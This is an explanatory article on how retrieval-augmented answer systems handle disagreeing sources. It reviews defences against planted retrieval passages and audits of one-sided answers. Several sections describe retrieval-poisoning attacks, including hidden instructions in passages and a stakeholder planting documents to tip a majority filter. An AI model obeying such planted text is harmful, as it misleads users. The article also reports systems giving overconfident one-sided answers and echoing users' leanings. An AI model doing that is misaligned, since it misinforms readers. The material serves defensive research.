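# Answering questions when well-supported sources disagree

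## Questions on which well-supported sources disagree

An answer system is software that replies to a question in its own words, usually from documents it has just looked up. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above many Google search results, are one example, and ChatGPT search and Perplexity work in much the same way. The documents often disagree. One page may be wrong, but several respectable pages can also give incompatible answers, because the question can mean more than one thing or because the people who study the matter have not settled it. The system still has to reply, and much of its reply depends on what its designers assumed about which documents to trust.

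### How an answer system produces a reply

Most answer systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents and a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) writes an answer from them. Without the search step, the model can use only what it learned in training, which may be out of date or incomplete.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of the procedure. The system ranks the available passages by relevance to the question and keeps the top few. It then combines an instruction, the question and those passages into one text and gives it to the model, which writes the reply. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual maximum at 20 passages.

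According to Google, its ordinary search rankings supply the pages for AI Overviews, and a model also runs related searches. For example, if someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model also searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The system then writes one response from the results and links to pages that support it.

Readers given a list of links weigh the sources themselves, and may notice that the third result contradicts the fourth and open both. When software writes the answer, it weighs the sources before the reader sees anything. Searching the web can also make the answer's wording less tentative. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the text when the model GPT-4o-mini answered from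 memory and 1.5% when it could search the web. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7%, so search did not make the model more assertive across the board. But tentative words, from which a reader might have learned that sources differ, fell by more.

Readers can still check the links, but few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 900 American adults clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, though some of that gap may come from the kind of search that brings up a summary. Summaries are now hard to avoid. When Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 representative user queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*,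 Google placed an AI Overview above the links for 51.5% of them, and for 93.8% of political queries.

### Ambiguous questions and contested questions

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Michael Jordan's birth year. Pages about the basketball player give 1963, and pages about the professor Michael I. Jordan give 1956. Both dates are correct, and the conflict disappears once it is clear which man is meant.

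Ambiguity about which event a question refers to is harder to handle than ambiguity between two people with the same name. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a study of ambiguity in real search queries, gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The question seems to have a single answer, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items from the study's data, uncertainty about which event the user meant was more common (39%) than uncertainty about which person or thing (23%). The person asking often cannot know that the question is ambiguous without first reading about the subject.

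Different answers do not always conflict. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, and all three are true at once. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, but they cannot both be right on one reading of the question. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two questions and counts only the one about Georgia as ambiguous.

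A contested question has a clear reading, but informed sources dispute the answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, set out to collect questions of this sort and paired them with real web pages arguing for yes and for no. One is "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" Another is whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A page in their collection describes a study of 100,000 French adults in which heavier consumers of artificial sweeteners had a slightly higher cancer risk, and notes that a study of that design could not prove aspartame to be the cause. The user can add as much detail as they like and the disagreement will still be there. (The presence of a page on each side is weaker evidence of a real dispute than it looks, because almost any claim has somebody on the web who denies it. The word "informed" matters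 in the definition.)

A question can be both ambiguous and contested, and the vacation question may be an example, even though Wan and colleagues were looking for unambiguous questions. "Beneficial" might mean that employees take more days off, that they are happier, or that they come out ahead financially when they leave the company, and the answer could well differ for each meaning. If the user says they mean days off, the question is no longer ambiguous, but two competent surveys may still disagree about whether people under such a policy take more days or fewer.

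This overlap makes it harder to sort questions automatically. A program that only tests whether retrieved answers are compatible would flag "1963" and "1956" as a conflict, and would do the same for "yes" and "no", but the test would not show why the sources disagree.

### The majority assumption

Designers of answer systems worried more urgently about bad pages than about ambiguity. The basic procedure gives the model all the passages at once, so a single passage can determine the reply. Xiang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overview once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web content. They also describe attacks in which someone plants a passage to make the system name Mount Fuji as the highest mountain.

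A planted passage can make a model much less accurate. Shen and colleagues gave a small model, Mistral-7B, ten retrieved passages for each question in a set about recent news, and it answered 64% correctly. When they replaced the last passage with one carrying hidden instructions to give a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 12%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell less, from 77% to 64%, but it dropped to 49% when the planted passage came first. Both models are weak by current standards, and newer ones may resist such tricks more often. People still have a motive to plant pages, though, since a company may want its own product to appear in the answer.

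The natural defence is to compare the passages and trust what most of them support. This rests on what can be called the majority assumption, that the sound documents form one consistent set that is larger than any other. It works well on the problem designers adopted it for. In the same test, Mistral-7B scored 60% under attack with a filter that kept the largest set of mutually consistent passages, and 12% without it. People reason this way too. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked paid annotators why they believed one of several conflicting search results, and the most common reason was that more of the results supported it.

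The assumption combines two claims. The first is that sound pages outnumber bad ones. Xiang and colleagues make a good argument for this, which is that if the useful honest passages did not outnumber the malicious ones, even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone. Search engines also make it difficult to push many bad pages to the top at once. The second claim is that the sound pages agree with each other. It gets much less attention, perhaps because the standard examples make it look obvious. Honest pages about the highest mountain may use "Everest" or "Sagarmatha", but both names refer to the same peak. The claim fails for a query about Michael Jordan, because several men have that name and honest pages describe different ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that a contradiction-free majority may not exist for highly ambiguous queries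 or for those with several valid viewpoints.

### Split evidence and how common it is

Suppose a system retrieves ten pages on Michael Jordan's birth year. Five give 1963, for the basketball player, four give 1956, for the professor, and one gives 1998, the false year that Wang and colleagues use in their version of the example. Pages that support the same answer without contradicting one another form a group. The majority assumption correctly excludes the 1998 page, but a rule that keeps only the largest group also discards the four accurate pages on the professor.

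Split evidence is retrieved evidence in which two or more well-supported groups of sources contradict each other. The ten pages above are split between 1963 and 1956. Ten pages on unlimited vacation could be split in the same proportions, and the smaller group would again be more than noise. Deciding whether a group is well supported takes some judgement. Four pages that copy one press release count as little more than one source, while a single careful review of the research might deserve more weight than all four.

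No study has measured how often split evidence in exactly this sense comes up, but two have measured something similar. Both use questions that people typed into Google.

The older one is AmbigQA (2020), for which Min and colleagues paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 such questions. Earlier researchers had treated each question as having one answer. In the two portions that another worker checked, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. This is the source of the often repeated finding that over half of ordinary search questions are ambiguous.

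The earlier estimate of how many questions are ambiguous is probably too high. Lee and colleagues applied a stricter test to questions from the same data and found that 206 previously flagged as ambiguous were not. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its supposedly competing answers were a mountain peak, a state and a country that all contain the same tree. Of the 1,679 questions from this source that they relabelled, 414, or about a quarter, were ambiguous. This shows how much the rate depends on the definition of ambiguity, but it is no better as an estimate of the true rate, because they were building a benchmark and not surveying what people ask.

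In the other study, Liu and colleagues took 1,510 questions that AmbigQA workers had labelled unambiguous and searched Google for each one. An annotator read up to ten results per question, one at a time, and noted the answer each gave on its own. For about 25% of the questions, the results gave more than one answer, and these questions had 2.47 distinct answers on average. For example, the results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album gave July 2011, June 2003 and "the end of the 2010s".

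*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) later restated this as a quarter of questions retrieving contradictory evidence, which is slightly stronger than what the original study measured. That study counted a conflict whenever two answers differed, even if they did not strictly contradict each other, and one differing result out of ten was enough. Only one annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is decent agreement but leaves room for error.

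Only 29% of the conflicted questions in the same study had an answer that at least half of the results supported. This figure is quoted less often, but it matters more for the majority assumption. In the other 71%, or roughly 18% of all the questions, no answer reached half. Some of those results were probably irrelevant and supported nothing, so in many cases one answer may still have had more support than any other, though the group supporting it would often have been small.

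These were also short factual questions, each supposed to have a single definite answer, so they were the least likely to produce conflicts. Sources conflicted on about 20% of questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% of those beginning with "how". The study excluded matters of opinion. Wan and colleagues' collection can't fill that gap, because they chose questions that were disputed and searched separately for pages on each side. We still don't know what share of everyday questions is contested.

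### Three ways to reply

When the evidence is split, an answer system can give one answer, give several, or ask the user a question.

| Reply | "When was Michael Jordan born?" | "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1963. | Yes. |
| Several answers | 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor. | Some sources support yes and others no, with the evidence for each. |
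| A clarifying question | Do you mean the basketball player or the professor? | Do you mean days off taken, or money when someone leaves? |

The plain procedure tends to produce a single answer because no step checks whether the passages agree. In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated. It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views but replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies.

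Min and colleagues proposed that the system return every plausible answer without a further exchange, pairing each with a version of the question rewritten so that only that answer fits. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes instead that the system ask the user a clarifying question and use the reply to choose the reading. It comes with a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions and a clarifying question for each. Shen and colleagues mention both options as possible extensions of their majority filter.

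A system can also combine these options. It might give 1963, add that a well-known professor of the same name has a different birth year, and offer to say more about him. Whichever reply it gives, it still has to discard the page that says 1998.

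## How majority-seeking systems end up choosing a side

### The case for trusting the majority

A majority of mediocre sources can be far more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. If eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. With three people the figure is 78%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. The same reasoning, applied to web pages instead of people, supports filtering search results by majority.

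The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the conditions the result depends on. Some fact must make one answer correct and the other incorrect, whatever the voters think. Each voter must be right more often than wrong. And one voter being right must not make another more likely to be right.

An ambiguous question breaks the condition that there is one correct answer. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two, so a vote between 1963 and 1956 only measures which man has more pages about him. A contested question may well have one correct answer, but its sources are seldom independent. Pages whose writers have never heard of each other can still rely on the same survey or expert, and if that source is wrong, they are all wrong. If four of the eleven pages repeat one study, four a second and three a third, there are only three independent sources, and the majority is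 right 78% of the time instead of 92%. If all eleven repeat a single study, the figure is 70%, the same as for one page.

Shared evidence can also mislead, making each page more likely to be wrong than right. Adding pages then makes a correct majority less likely. Eleven independent pages that are each right with probability 0.3 give a correct majority only 8% of the time. The vote count doesn't show whether the shared evidence is misleading.

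Even when every condition holds, the 92% is an average over lopsided votes and close ones. After a vote of six to five, five pages on each side cancel out, so the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single page (assuming that neither answer was likelier to begin with). If the sources are evenly split, Condorcet's reasoning gives no grounds for confidence in either answer. A system that reports the winner without the margin therefore leaves out most of the information in the vote.

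### RobustRAG and separate answers

In 2024 Xiang and colleagues built RobustRAG, the first majority-based defence with a mathematical guarantee against planted passages. It has the model answer from each passage separately, or from small batches, so a planted passage can spoil only one answer. It then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, a system can combine the answers by a simple vote. If the honest passages put one answer ahead by four votes and an attacker can plant at most three passages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the planted passages contain, though the winning answer may still be wrong.

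Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of Xiang and colleagues' two methods counts keywords instead. The system extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each word once per answer, and discards the words that appear too rarely. The model then writes the reply from the question and the remaining words, listed alphabetically, without using the passages again. Applied to the Michael Jordan pages, this might keep both 1963 and 1956, since each appears several times. But the model would receive both years alongside words such as "basketball" and "professor", with nothing to show which year goes with which word.

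The other method builds the reply one word or word fragment at a time. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is given each passage separately, and the system adds up these probabilities and takes the word with the highest total. For short answers, any lead is enough. For long ones, the system requires a minimum lead, and if no word has it, uses the word the model would have written without any passages.

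When sources split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the first word of the model's answer may determine the rest. Either a tiny lead for one side or the model's own memory decides that word. Each later word has to follow from the words already written, so a model that has begun with "Yes" must continue that sentence even when it is reading a passage that supports "no."

Xiang and colleagues report that the design cut the success rate of planted passages from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news. The researchers could prove that its answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages. The design was weakest on long answers, because a list of keywords loses most of what a paragraph contains.

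### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, also starts from separate answers, but it uses them to choose documents. The model then writes the reply from the full text of the chosen documents. The basic version, for up to about 20 documents, works like this:

1. The search step supplies documents in ranked order, and the model answers the question from each one alone. If a document has nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know" and the system drops the document.
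2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers. It is a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If it puts the probability of contradiction above 0.5, the pair counts as contradictory.
3. The system builds a contradiction graph, with a point for each document and a line between each contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest independent set, meaning the largest selection of points with no line between any two of them. Ten documents allow only 1,024 selections, so the system simply checks them all.
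5. If several sets tie for largest, it compares their document numbers in order, much as a dictionary orders words by their letters. The set {1, 2, 3} comes before {1, 2, 5}, so it wins.
6. The model writes the reply from the documents in the winning set and sees no others.

The conference slides by Shen and colleagues give the example of a question about the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Documents 1 and 2 lead to the answer "iPhone 14", document 3 to "iPhone", and documents 4 and 5, both planted, to "fakePhone". "iPhone" and "iPhone 14" don't contradict each other, so the first three documents form the largest set that agrees, and the planted ones are discarded.

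The threshold of 0.5 hardly matters. Shen and colleagues got similar results with values from 0.2 to 0.8, because the inference model's estimates are usually close to 0 or 1. The tie-break in favor of document 1 is better justified. Search engine companies have worked for over two decades to keep spam out of the top results, so a planted page is more likely to be ninth than first. That is a good reason to prefer document 1 when the other document may be spam, but a much weaker one when two honest authors disagree.

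### How well it resists attack

With the filter, GPT-4o-mini kept most of its accuracy on the news questions. It scored 76% with no attack, 76% with a planted passage in last place, and 70% with the planted passage in first place.

The filter makes the most difference for long answers. Shen and colleagues also had the models write short biographies, which a stronger model graded out of 100. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 to 10 when the last of ten passages carried hidden instructions. It scored 79 with the filter and 61 with RobustRAG's keyword method. Several planted documents did more damage, but when four of ten were planted, Mistral-7B still answered about 52% of the news questions correctly with the filter, compared with about 26% with the keyword method. The extra steps raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

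One check suggests that the contradiction graph contributes less than the design implies. It reversed the verdict on each pair of answers with probability one half, which turns the graph into pure noise. With a planted document in last place, Mistral-7B still answered 51% of the news questions correctly. Most of the filter's improvement over the plain procedure, from 12% to 60%, must therefore come from something else, probably from dropping irrelevant documents and giving the model fewer of the rest. With only 100 news questions, differences of a few points mean little, but this gap is far larger.

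These tests can't show what happens when honest sources disagree, because they are scored as if every question had a settled answer. A system that picks one reading of an ambiguous question gets full marks if the answer key has the same reading. Ambiguity was probably common in the tests, because Shen and colleagues took 500 questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries that Min and colleagues had relabelled for AmbigQA.

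The majorities were also smaller than one would expect from ten documents. On average, only 26% of the documents for a news question contained the correct answer word for word. Some others will have had it in different words, but once the irrelevant documents are removed, the vote may often be among three or four, so a single document can easily decide the result.

### What the guarantee requires

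Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the largest consistent set is very unlikely to contain a planted document. Suppose the search returns k documents, of which m are honest. Write ε₁ for the probability that the inference model reports a contradiction between two honest documents, and ε₂ for the probability that it misses one between an honest document and a planted one. The theorem has three conditions:

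- An attacker controls at most one fifth of the k documents.
- ε₁ is less than μ/m, where μ is some number below ½.
- ε₂ is less than ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where e is about 2.718 and δ is a small number between 0 and 1.

If all three hold, the probability that a planted document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

In the proof, the limit on ε₁ means that the graph has few lines between honest documents. Removing at most one document per line leaves a consistent set, so more than half of the honest documents almost certainly remain together. A planted document can join a set of that size only if the inference model misses its contradiction with every honest document in the set. The model may well miss one contradiction, but it is very unlikely to miss them all if errors on different pairs are independent, as the proof assumes.

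For ten honest documents, the second condition requires ε₁ to be below 5%. Ten documents make 45 pairs, so the graph can have no more than about two lines between honest documents on average. The limit on ε₂ is looser, but for ten honest documents it never exceeds about a third.

The theorem applies only when k is large. For smaller k, Shen and colleagues ran simulations in which 5% of honest pairs were wrongly marked as contradictory and contradictions were missed in 20% or 40% of mixed pairs. The risk stayed near zero until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were planted.

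A simpler proof covers an inference model that never errs. It shows that if fewer than half of the documents are planted, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents. Its first step assumes that every pair of honest documents is consistent. This is half of the majority assumption, and the proof does not justify it.

### Ten documents on unlimited vacation

For an example where that premise is false, suppose someone asks whether unlimited vacation time benefits employees, and the search returns ten honest, relevant documents. Documents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 support a yes, and the other five support a no.

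Each "yes" contradicts each "no", so the contradiction graph has 25 lines, all between the two camps. The largest independent sets are {1, 3, 4, 7, 9} and {2, 5, 6, 8, 10}, with five documents each. The tie-break selects the set that contains document 1, so the model that writes the reply receives only the five "yes" documents and will presumably answer yes. Telling it to present both sides would do little good, because it has no "no" documents and could only use what it learned in training.

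If documents 1 and 2 swap places in the search results, the system chooses the five documents that say no, even though the evidence is the same.

Shen and colleagues also describe a version for larger collections that weights documents by rank. The first document counts as 1, and each later one counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. The basic version doesn't use these weights, but they are convenient for measuring how evenly the ranked evidence is divided.

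| Arrangement of the ten documents | Documents, yes–no | Share of weight, yes–no | What the writing model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 5–5 | 54–46 | Five that say yes |
| Documents 1 and 2 change places | 5–5 | 52–48 | Five that say no |
| A "no" document replaces document 9 | 4–6 | 47–53 | Six that say no |
| Documents 1 to 4 say yes, the rest no | 4–6 | 53–47 | Six that say no |

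The shares of weight barely change from row to row, but the reply flips from one extreme to the other. In the second row, the system chooses "no" although "yes" has slightly more weight. Choosing the set with the greatest total weight, as Shen and colleagues suggest, would fix this, but the model would still receive sources from only one side.

Real pages are less clear-cut than these. A careful review of the research might lead the model to answer "it depends", which may not register as contradicting either side. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues tried to defeat their own filter, they found that the inference model rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A". Such a review would probably stay in the chosen set whichever side won, giving the writing model at least one page that mentions the dispute.

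The version for larger collections might also do better, though not really by design. It draws 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring documents with higher weights. The model answers from each sample, and the method then looks for the largest consistent set of samples. With the ten vacation documents, about half of the samples would pair a "yes" with a "no". If the model hedged on those, both sides could reach the final step. Shen and colleagues did not test this on contested questions.

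### Why the guarantee lapses

In the vacation example, 25 of the 45 pairs of honest documents (56%) contradict each other, but the theorem requires a rate below 5%. The theorem describes ε₁ as an error rate, yet the inference model has made no errors here, since the documents really do disagree. The proof depends only on how many lines there are between honest documents, so a correct line counts against the guarantee as much as a mistaken one. A better inference model would therefore not restore the guarantee.

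The lack of a guarantee matters only once someone with a stake in the dispute plants documents. Suppose four honest documents say yes, four say no, and a company that sells unlimited-vacation schemes plants two more that say yes. Two documents out of ten is within the limit of one fifth, but the largest consistent set now has six members and includes both planted ones. The planted documents contradict only half of the honest ones, whereas the theorem requires the inference model to detect a contradiction in at least about two thirds of the pairs of planted and honest documents. The company can therefore beat the filter without outnumbering the honest documents, by joining one side of an existing disagreement.

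Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a contradiction-free majority may not exist, and say that the algorithm would then still favour the view that the highest-ranked documents support. That is true when sets tie in size, but otherwise the algorithm chooses the largest set. In the last row of the table, the four highest-ranked documents all support "yes", but the system selects the six that support "no".

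Both remedies they suggest, summarising each perspective or asking a clarifying question, depend on first detecting that there are several large consistent sets of highly ranked documents. They have not built or tested either one. The detection should be cheap, at least for ten documents, because the search for the largest set already examines every possible selection. It comes across {2, 5, 6, 8, 10} and throws it away. (A tie doesn't always mean two views, since tied sets can share most of their documents, so the system would also need some way of grouping them.)

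### Defences published in 2026

Much of the later work shares the same premises. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation and defences against them, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) place ReliabilityRAG in a family they call consistency-based filtering. These methods assume that planted documents tend to be inconsistent with the other evidence, but an honest minority view is inconsistent with it too.

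*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how documents affect a model's internal state instead of comparing answers. It feeds the question to a separate small model, first alone and then with each document in turn, and records the change each document causes. After subtracting the average change, it finds a central point among the documents and measures how far each one lies from that point and from its nearest neighbours. It keeps the closest documents, but never more than half, so at most five out of ten.

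Their proof has a condition they call "honest majority", under which fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. It also requires any two honest documents to be closer to each other than a planted document is to any honest one. On the vacation question, an honest "yes" and an honest "no" would have to be closer together than an honest "yes" and a planted "yes". That is implausible if the internal changes reflect a document's stance, as Quan and colleagues argue they do. With five documents on each side, the remaining documents could come from one side or both, and the method has no rule for keeping both.

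RAGSentinel defends well against a few planted pages. With one planted document in ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time in the main tests. When four or more were planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The filter can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 76% to 61%. Quan and colleagues list the honest-majority premise as a limitation, but they propose tolerating more planted documents, which would not help with honest disagreement. They also warn that filtering mistakes can leave users with confidently wrong answers and no visible sign of failure.

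Another defence reverses the majority rule. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *GuardRAG* that planted documents tend to resemble one another, because the attacker wrote them all to push the same answer. In 862 of 900 test cases, a standard grouping method put all the planted documents into a single cluster. GuardRAG scores each cluster of three or more documents by its relevance to the question, its size and how alike its members are, then deletes the cluster with the highest score.

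If the five "yes" pages on unlimited vacation read alike and formed the highest-scoring cluster, GuardRAG would delete them, while ReliabilityRAG would keep them and delete the other five. Two defences against the same attack could then give opposite answers from the same ten pages. This may be rare because GuardRAG groups texts by general similarity, which may not match the two sides of a dispute, and it leaves documents alone when they are only loosely alike. In the main tests, it wrongly removed between 0% and 10% of the honest documents. But those tests, like the others, used questions with a reference answer, so they don't measure how often GuardRAG would delete all the documents on one side of a dispute.

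*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to handling split evidence well. The model answers from each document separately, and the system then runs a new search for each candidate answer, leaving out the documents that the candidates came from. It doesn't simply choose the answer that had the most documents in the first search. On the vacation question, it could look for further evidence for both "yes" and "no", which gives the answer with fewer documents a fair chance.

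The last stage undoes much of this. The model filters conflicting and unsupported claims out of the new documents, compares the rest with its own memory and writes one final answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which the model narrows three candidate car models to one. They define a successful attack by reference to "the correct answer" to each question, so the design doesn't allow for a question with two correct answers.

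## How often systems give one side, and what it does to readers

Most companies keep the workings of their answer systems private, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT search or Perplexity filters out pages that disagree with the majority. But outsiders can count how often the answers give only one side of a dispute, and test how those answers affect readers.

### The DeepTRACE audit

The most detailed count comes from *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported the results as of August 2025. Four were ordinary search modes, from OpenAI's GPT, You.com, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The other five, from the same four companies and Google (Gemini), were deep-research modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report with citations.

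The questions included 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contentious proposals. Each question leaned towards one position. A language model split every answer into statements, usually single sentences, and labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's position (pro), disagreeing with it (con) or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one pro and one con statement. The model also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5. A one-sided answer rated 5 counted as overconfident.

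In the search modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing Copilot, roughly 50% to 80% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided. Perplexity had the highest rate, just over 83%. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 18.8 statements, so lack of space doesn't explain the missing side. The next table gives the rates for the deep-research modes and for GPT-5's web search. The figures for statements are averages over all 303 questions, while the last two columns cover only the debate questions.

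| System | Statements per answer | Statements that address the question | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 88% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 53 | 46% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 23% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 35 | 41% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 24 | 12% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
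| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 13% | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call any one-sided rate of 40% or more problematic, and every system exceeded 40%. Perplexity's search mode used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers, whereas fewer than 20% of the answers from any deep-research mode were overconfident.

The test is lenient, because one statement on each side is enough to pass. A report with 140 sentences in favour of banning bottled water and one against would count as balanced. More than half of GPT-5's deep-research reports on debate questions still failed, despite their length.

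The test also counts an answer with only neutral statements as one-sided, which pushes the rates up and may account for part of Copilot's 94.8%. Copilot's answers contained only about five statements that addressed the question, and none of them was overconfident, so many of the answers may have been vague rather than partisan. The model's confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of two human annotators, but the researchers give no such figure for the sorting of statements into pro and con. They also didn't judge whether an answer was right, and on some debate questions the evidence may favour one side.

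The wording of the questions probably matters most. One asks, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks for reasons against something may be content with only those. When the researchers asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, it mostly made the case for a ban. When they asked why we should not, it mostly made the case against, and reported that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink. Here the user's phrasing determined the side, whereas in a majority filter the number and rank of the documents determine it. A neutral question, such as whether unlimited vacation time benefits employees, might get a one-sided answer less often.

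### Audits of current systems

The models in DeepTRACE are now more than a year old, and some of the figures may be older. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, reports the same range of 50% to 80% and the same 18.8 statements for Perplexity, from data collected in August 2024.

The 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews measured sources, wording and variety, but did not repeat the count of pro and con statements. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. In every category of query, the text of AI answers varied less than that of ordinary search results. This fits with a tendency to give one view, but varied text can still omit a second position, and a short summary in a uniform style can still describe both sides.

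Huang and colleagues found that tentative words made up 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews, an even lower share than in GPT-4o-mini's search answers. They also compared each summary with the pages it cited and found that the summaries drew too little on negatively worded pages and on social media. A page that criticises a policy could therefore be cited but contribute little to the answer.

Google can also show conflicting answers on a single results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. The AI Overview and the featured snippet, an older box that quotes one web page, disagreed on 33% of them. Readers who see both answers are at least warned that the question is not simple.

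Tests of the underlying models suggest that some systems still follow the user's wording, while others do not. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on about 50 public-policy questions. GPT, Qwen and Ministral amplified the user's leaning, Grok tended to override it, and Claude Sonnet and Meta's Muse often reached no verdict. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that answers closely follow an explicit request to support or oppose something, but follow a hint of the user's view much more weakly.

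The most telling test comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which used small artificial document collections with evidence evenly divided between a correct and an incorrect answer. Each model received a hypothesis before it searched. A wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, mainly because the model gave the wrong answer outright instead of hedging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable effect. The DeepTRACE percentages are thus a poor guide to any particular system in late 2026, but the problem they describe has not disappeared.

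### Whether one-sided answers shift opinions

A single summary can move opinions a little. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. Compared with the control group, attitudes were 0.25 standard deviations more favourable among people who saw the benefit summary and 0.27 less favourable among those who saw the harm summary. A favourable shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 60th.

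The effect on what people intended to do was less consistent. Harm summaries changed both intentions and support for related policies by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened only the effect of harm summaries on attitudes.

Xu and colleagues could not show the effect of leaving out the other side, because their control group saw no summary. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer in a preliminary test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. Among 2,922 participants, the favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three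 weeks later, the difference was still 0.10.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. About 59% changed their opinion after talking to one that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. With fewer than 30 people in each group, only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

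Mentioning the other side may not be enough to prevent a shift. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, assigned 774 people at random to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". The replies acknowledged the opposing view, yet the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates. All of those replies would probably have passed the DeepTRACE test. (The model was GPT-3.5, but the result concerns how people read a lopsided answer, which newer models don't necessarily change.)

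The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is a reason not to exaggerate the total effect. They had 3,160 people use a chatbot platform they built. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the participant's view moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

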